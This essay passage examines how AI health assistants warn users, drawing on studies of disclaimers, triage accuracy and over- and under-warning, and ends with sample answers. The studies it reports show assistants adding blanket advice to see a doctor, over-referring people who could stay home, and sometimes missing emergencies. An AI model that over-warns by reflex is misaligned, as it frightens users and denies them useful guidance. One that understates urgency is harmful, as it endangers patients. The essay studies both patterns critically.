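Makers of machines and chemicals often start a warning with a signal word. Under ANSI Z535, the American standard for safety signs, "danger" means a hazard will kill or seriously injure anyone who doesn't avoid it. "Warning" means it could, and "caution" means it could cause a minor or moderate injury. In experiments by Michael Wogalter and other psychologists, people generally ranked "danger" highest but often saw little difference between "warning" and "caution".

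Even someone who knew the standard would learn little about probability from these words. A drug that kills 1 patient in 10 and one that kills 1 in 100,000 could both carry the word "warning". A signal word can draw the woman's attention to the sentence about bleeding, but the sentence still has to include the figure.

Signal words also lose their effect if people see them too often. Web browsers provide some of the best evidence of this habituation. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed over 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious websites, but 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. In Chrome, they dismissed the most common connection error faster and more often than other errors, as habituation would predict. But Firefox users clicked past only a third of their connection warnings, so the design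 of the warning probably mattered too.

False alarms can do similar damage. In 2009, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornado warnings with casualties. They estimated that tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. These areas may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that false alarms can lead to deaths by making people ignore real warnings.

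### Why fear needs an action

A frightening message can motivate people to protect themselves, or to stop thinking about the danger. According to a theory called the Extended Parallel Process Model, the outcome depends on whether they believe they can do something that works. A smoker who reads about lung cancer and sees no way to quit may simply avoid the subject.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 127 papers, which found that fear-based messages were generally effective, but more so when they also explained how to respond. This supports a weaker claim than the theory's, since fear alone didn't fail on average. But an assistant can add an instruction in one sentence, so it has little reason to leave it out.

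The action has to be one the user can take. "Monitor for gastrointestinal haemorrhage" is no use to someone who doesn't know what to look for, whereas "go to an emergency department if your stools turn black and sticky" gives them a sign they can see.

### General warnings about AI

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a fuller warning works better than "AI can make mistakes". Of 500 American adults, 116 saw only that line, at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card named a risk of using language models, showed an example of a bad answer to a health question, and explained what was wrong with it. Some read about general risks and others about risks specific to health. Some also read how language models work. Everyone then saw the same five health chats and answered questions about trust.

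Average trust was 3.13 on a 5-point scale with the standard line and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones, while explaining how the models work made no clear difference. But people who read the cards were no more confident about deciding when to rely on an assistant. They averaged 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

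The cards' effects depended on what people already knew. Among those who saw only the standard line, people who did worst on a two-question quiz about AI trusted assistants most and felt most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered trust most in this group. They raised confidence about when to rely on an assistant only among people who did well on the quiz, and lowered it among people who dislike effortful thinking. Zhou and colleagues made many comparisons without a prior hypothesis, so some of these patterns may be due to chance, though the link between quiz scores and confidence was fairly strong.

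The cards' effect also depended on the task. The cards made people less inclined to choose an assistant over a search engine for medical questions and for advice on living with an impairment. They had no clear effect on that choice for emotional companionship, the only task for which people preferred an assistant with or without the cards.

Zhou and colleagues regard the drop in trust as a correction, partly because it brought less knowledgeable people's views closer to those of more knowledgeable people, but this is only indirect evidence. The cards showed bad answers without indicating how common they were, so they would probably lower trust in an excellent assistant as well as in a poor one. The study also didn't measure whether people relied on right answers and rejected wrong ones. It had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect.

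The participants' comments suggest why confidence didn't rise. Many concluded that they should verify important information, but few mentioned what they would verify or how. An assistant that has just told the woman what dose to take could also tell her what to check and how: "Check this against the leaflet in the box before you take it."

### Disclaimers and advice to see a doctor

Some answers include a disclaimer, such as "I am an AI and not qualified to give medical advice". In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

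The starting point is uncertain because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the decline continued through the later years. Disclaimers were also rare in answers where a mistake could be most dangerous. Across all years, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety.

Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the question is. They didn't test whether disclaimers change what people do. They also didn't count "I suggest you consult your physician" as a disclaimer, so their figures don't show that models stopped advising people to see a doctor.

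Models still recommend a professional very often. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health. Overall, 85% recommended a professional and 11% contained a disclaimer. Among answers to patients or caregivers, 95% recommended a professional. Earlier models also used disclaimers more than average for mental health, the only subject this study covered, so the 11% isn't evidence that disclaimers have returned since 2025.

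If advice appears in 95% of answers, it gives users almost no information about which problems are urgent. Someone who needs help tonight and someone with a passing worry will both read that they should talk to a professional. To work as a warning, the advice has to differ between them, for example by specifying whom to contact and how soon.

Safety messages can also appear inconsistently. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenAI's consumer health service. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when it also contained normal blood results, which have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line.

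### Dangers that users don't ask about

A user who doesn't know about a harm can't ask about it. Cancer screening, for example, can raise false alarms and lead to treatment for cancers that would never have caused trouble, but many people think of a test as harmless.

*Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI* (Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues, 2025) tested three chatbots from 2024 on mammography and the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. It scored their answers against standards for health information, which require numbers for benefits and harms, the quality of the evidence, and an explanation of what a positive result means. The questions varied in how much they revealed about what a good answer should contain. An uninformed question might ask for "the disadvantage" of a test, while an informed one might ask for its absolute effect, meaning how many people it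 harms.

The informed questions produced much better answers. Even so, ChatGPT and Gemini earned less than half the available points, and Mistral's Le Chat did only somewhat better.

In a second study, 300 people in Britain asked the same chatbots about screening in their own words. A typical question was seven words long. The answers earned about 17% of the points on a broad measure of quality and 13% on one focused on what people need to make a decision. Half the participants had first read a reminder to ask about their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how likely these were. The answers they received were moderately better but still fell far short of the standards.

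The task partly explains the low scores. Participants had to ask about screening in general, but two-thirds of the points on the second measure were for the benefits and harms of a particular test. The chatbots are also old, and newer ones may do better. But the effect of the wording is a problem whatever the average score, because the people who know least about a danger will ask the least informed questions. Rebitschek and colleagues suggest that developers could build the reminder into the assistant's own instructions, but add that doing this automatically could make users less involved in their decisions.

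### Judging how urgent a symptom is

Triage means deciding how soon someone needs care and where. Language models tend to triage written cases somewhat more accurately than laypeople. A systematic review by Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, found accuracies of 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople.

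This advantage can disappear when a person and a model work together. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what they would do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

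| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a model chose the right level of care about as often as people with one, and were better at naming a relevant condition. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Information got lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often didn't include it in their final answer. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

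In a German trial, an assistant made people more cautious but no more accurate. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, in which 600 people read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then read advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and chose again.

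| Share of correct choices | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Before Ada | After Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 54.8% | 54.2% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Emergencies | 68.2% | 90.9% | 63.6% | 81.8% |
| Self-care cases | 16.3% | 8.1% | 13.1% | 36.9% |

The improvement for emergencies could be due to chance, because few participants saw one. The changes for patients who needed only self-care were statistically significant. Before getting advice, participants sent most of these patients to a doctor unnecessarily. ChatGPT's advice halved the share of participants who recognised that the patient could stay at home, while Ada's nearly tripled it, so reading about symptoms doesn't have to make people more cautious.

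In interviews with another 24 people, Kopka and colleagues found some likely reasons. One participant complained that ChatGPT recommended a doctor "especially if your symptoms are new", although he had already described them. Another was fairly sure that a problem wasn't urgent but became confused when the answer listed the worst diagnoses first. People who couldn't make sense of an answer often decided to see a doctor quickly.

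All the models in these trials are now old. A newer model might ask better questions and write clearer advice, but only a new trial with real users could show how much that helps, since the models in Bean's study also did well when tested without users.

### Do assistants warn too little or too much?

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health warned too little in some cases and too much in others. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms, which produced 960 answers. In clear emergencies, 33 of 64 answers recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. When the patient could safely stay at home, 83 of 128 answers recommended seeing a doctor, though none recommended going to an emergency department.

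The first result alarmed many people, but it is based on only two illnesses. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the rest. In a further test with strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other well-known emergencies, the service made no such errors in 128 answers. OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product.

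*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) supports part of that objection. The original test made the service choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. The 2026 study tested six leading models on the same cases in four formats. The table shows how often the models' advice in the emergency cases was rated not urgent enough.

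| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | Letter only | 20.8% |

When cases were written in the patient's style, every free-text answer scored as a failure recommended care one level below the emergency department. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check them. The scoring did not count this conditional advice to go to the emergency department. Of all the free-text answers to cases in this style, 60% gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to find out.

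This shows that the 52% figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often assistants miss emergencies, but the answers may still have been unsafe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself. Three doctors in the original study classified the asthma case as an emergency, but the one doctor who checked answers for theirs didn't think it had to be classified that way. A plan with several conditions works only if a frightened person reads to the end and carries out each step, and Bean's participants lost important information in much simpler exchanges.

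Other tests from 2026 also found missed emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems to three assistants in July. ChatGPT-5.5's advice wasn't urgent enough on 8% of the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. The assistants could answer freely, so having to choose a lettered option can't explain these errors.

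*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* found that ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies in a small set of cases, including one that the British health service's online symptom checker missed. Both assistants erred only by overstating urgency, as they did for a kidney infection. Five emergencies are far too few to show that either assistant is safe.

An answer can also contain the right warning but put it where the user may miss it. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.5 what to do about feeling dizzy. The answer began with advice to sit down and sip water, then listed a dozen symptoms that would call for an ambulance and discussed common causes. Proper advice depended on the user's other symptoms, but the question about them came only at the end, which a dizzy person might not reach.

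Hua and colleagues then tested 11 models on cases in which patients revealed their symptoms gradually. Even when told to be brief, safe and practical, the models asked for more information in only about a third of the cases that required it. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified the answers, so its judgement may have influenced the result. But the failure to ask would help explain why the same assistant can warn both too much and too little, because it is guessing at facts that the user could supply.

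### The costs of each mistake

The case for leaning towards caution is that the two mistakes are unequal. Missing an emergency can kill someone, whereas an unnecessary visit usually costs time and money. If a missed emergency does harm *M* and an unnecessary visit costs *C*, an assistant should send someone to hospital when the chance *p* of an emergency satisfies

$$p>\frac{C}{C+M}$$

If missing an emergency is 199 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the assistant should send people for care once the chance of an emergency reaches 1 in 200. Nearly all the people it sends could then turn out to be fine. Bean's results strengthen the case for a low threshold, because people left out symptoms and tended to underestimate urgency.

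*The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues the opposite. It objects to accepting the distress of vulnerable people, such as those with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, to keep everyone else safe. It cites research in which 30% to 50% of people who looked up health questions online already had health anxiety. That research covered web searches, so the share among users of assistants may differ. Unnecessary emergency department visits can also hurt people with real emergencies. Hua and colleagues cite evidence linking crowded departments to delays and worse outcomes.

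The formula also assumes that people follow every warning, but they may not if most warnings turn out to be false. Suppose 1,000 people consult an assistant and 10 of them have an emergency.

| Invented example | Selective assistant | Cautious assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People it sends to hospital | 100 | 500 |
| Emergencies among them | 9 | 10 |
| Share of people who go | 90% | 60% |
| Emergencies that reach hospital, on average | 8.1 | 6 |

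The cautious assistant recognises every emergency but gets fewer of the people having one to hospital. It would get more of them there only if more than 81% of people followed its advice. Nobody knows what percentage of people really follow assistants' advice, because these trials didn't track people through months of false alarms.

The argument for caution is therefore strongest when the harm is grave and the precaution is easy, such as a phone call. It is a weak reason to add the same warning to every answer, because making an assistant more cautious in every case would catch more emergencies but also frighten more people who could stay at home. To reduce both mistakes, the assistant has to get better at distinguishing emergencies from cases that can be managed at home. In the test of ChatGPT Health, adding measurements and test results cut the referral rate for patients who could stay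 at home from 95.3% to 34.4%, though it didn't clearly help with emergencies. Most people don't have laboratory results, but they can answer a question about their temperature or whether they can walk steadily.

### Three hard cases

The risk of bleeding on the arthritis tablet is small but grave. If the assistant stresses the deaths, it may scare the woman off a useful medicine, and if it stresses the small number, she may ignore the first signs. It could write:

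> "About 5 in 10,000 people have serious stomach bleeding in their first year on this tablet, and about 1 in 10 of those people die. The trial included hardly anyone over 70, so your risk could be higher. If your stools turn black and sticky, or you vomit blood, stop taking the tablet and go to an emergency department straight away."

The figures keep the danger in proportion, and the last sentence prepares her for it without encouraging her to worry in the meantime. If she writes that her stools are already black, the assistant should start by telling her to get medical care now and leave out the figures.

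The headaches that 1 in 10 people get from the tablet are the reverse, common but mild. Suppose they usually pass within a few days. A signal word or advice to see a doctor would make them sound as important as the bleeding. A plain sentence is enough, unless the obvious remedy has a risk of its own:

> "About 10 in 100 people get a headache on this tablet, and 90 don't. The headache is usually mild and passes within a few days. Ask a pharmacist before you take ibuprofen for it, because taking ibuprofen with this tablet could make stomach bleeding more likely."

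The hardest case is a danger that the assistant is unsure about. Suppose someone sends a photo of a wild mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat. The assistant thinks it is an edible field mushroom but can't rule out a death cap, which is deadly. "I'm not sure, but it might be best not to eat it" puts the doubt in the wrong place, because the assistant is unsure what the mushroom is, not what the person should do. A better answer would be:

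> "Don't eat it. It looks like a field mushroom, but I can't rule out a death cap from a photo, and a death cap can kill you. If anyone has already eaten some, call a poison centre or the emergency services now, even if they feel well, because symptoms can take many hours to start."

The assistant gives no percentage because it has no measured success rate for photos like this one. It can still give a firm warning, because the user loses almost nothing by throwing away a mushroom.

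Firm advice is riskier when the precaution could do harm. If the assistant isn't sure whether the arthritis tablet is safe with the woman's blood pressure medicine, telling her to take neither could leave her blood pressure dangerously high. It should tell her to call a pharmacist before she takes the first arthritis tablet, and to keep taking her blood pressure medicine as usual until then.
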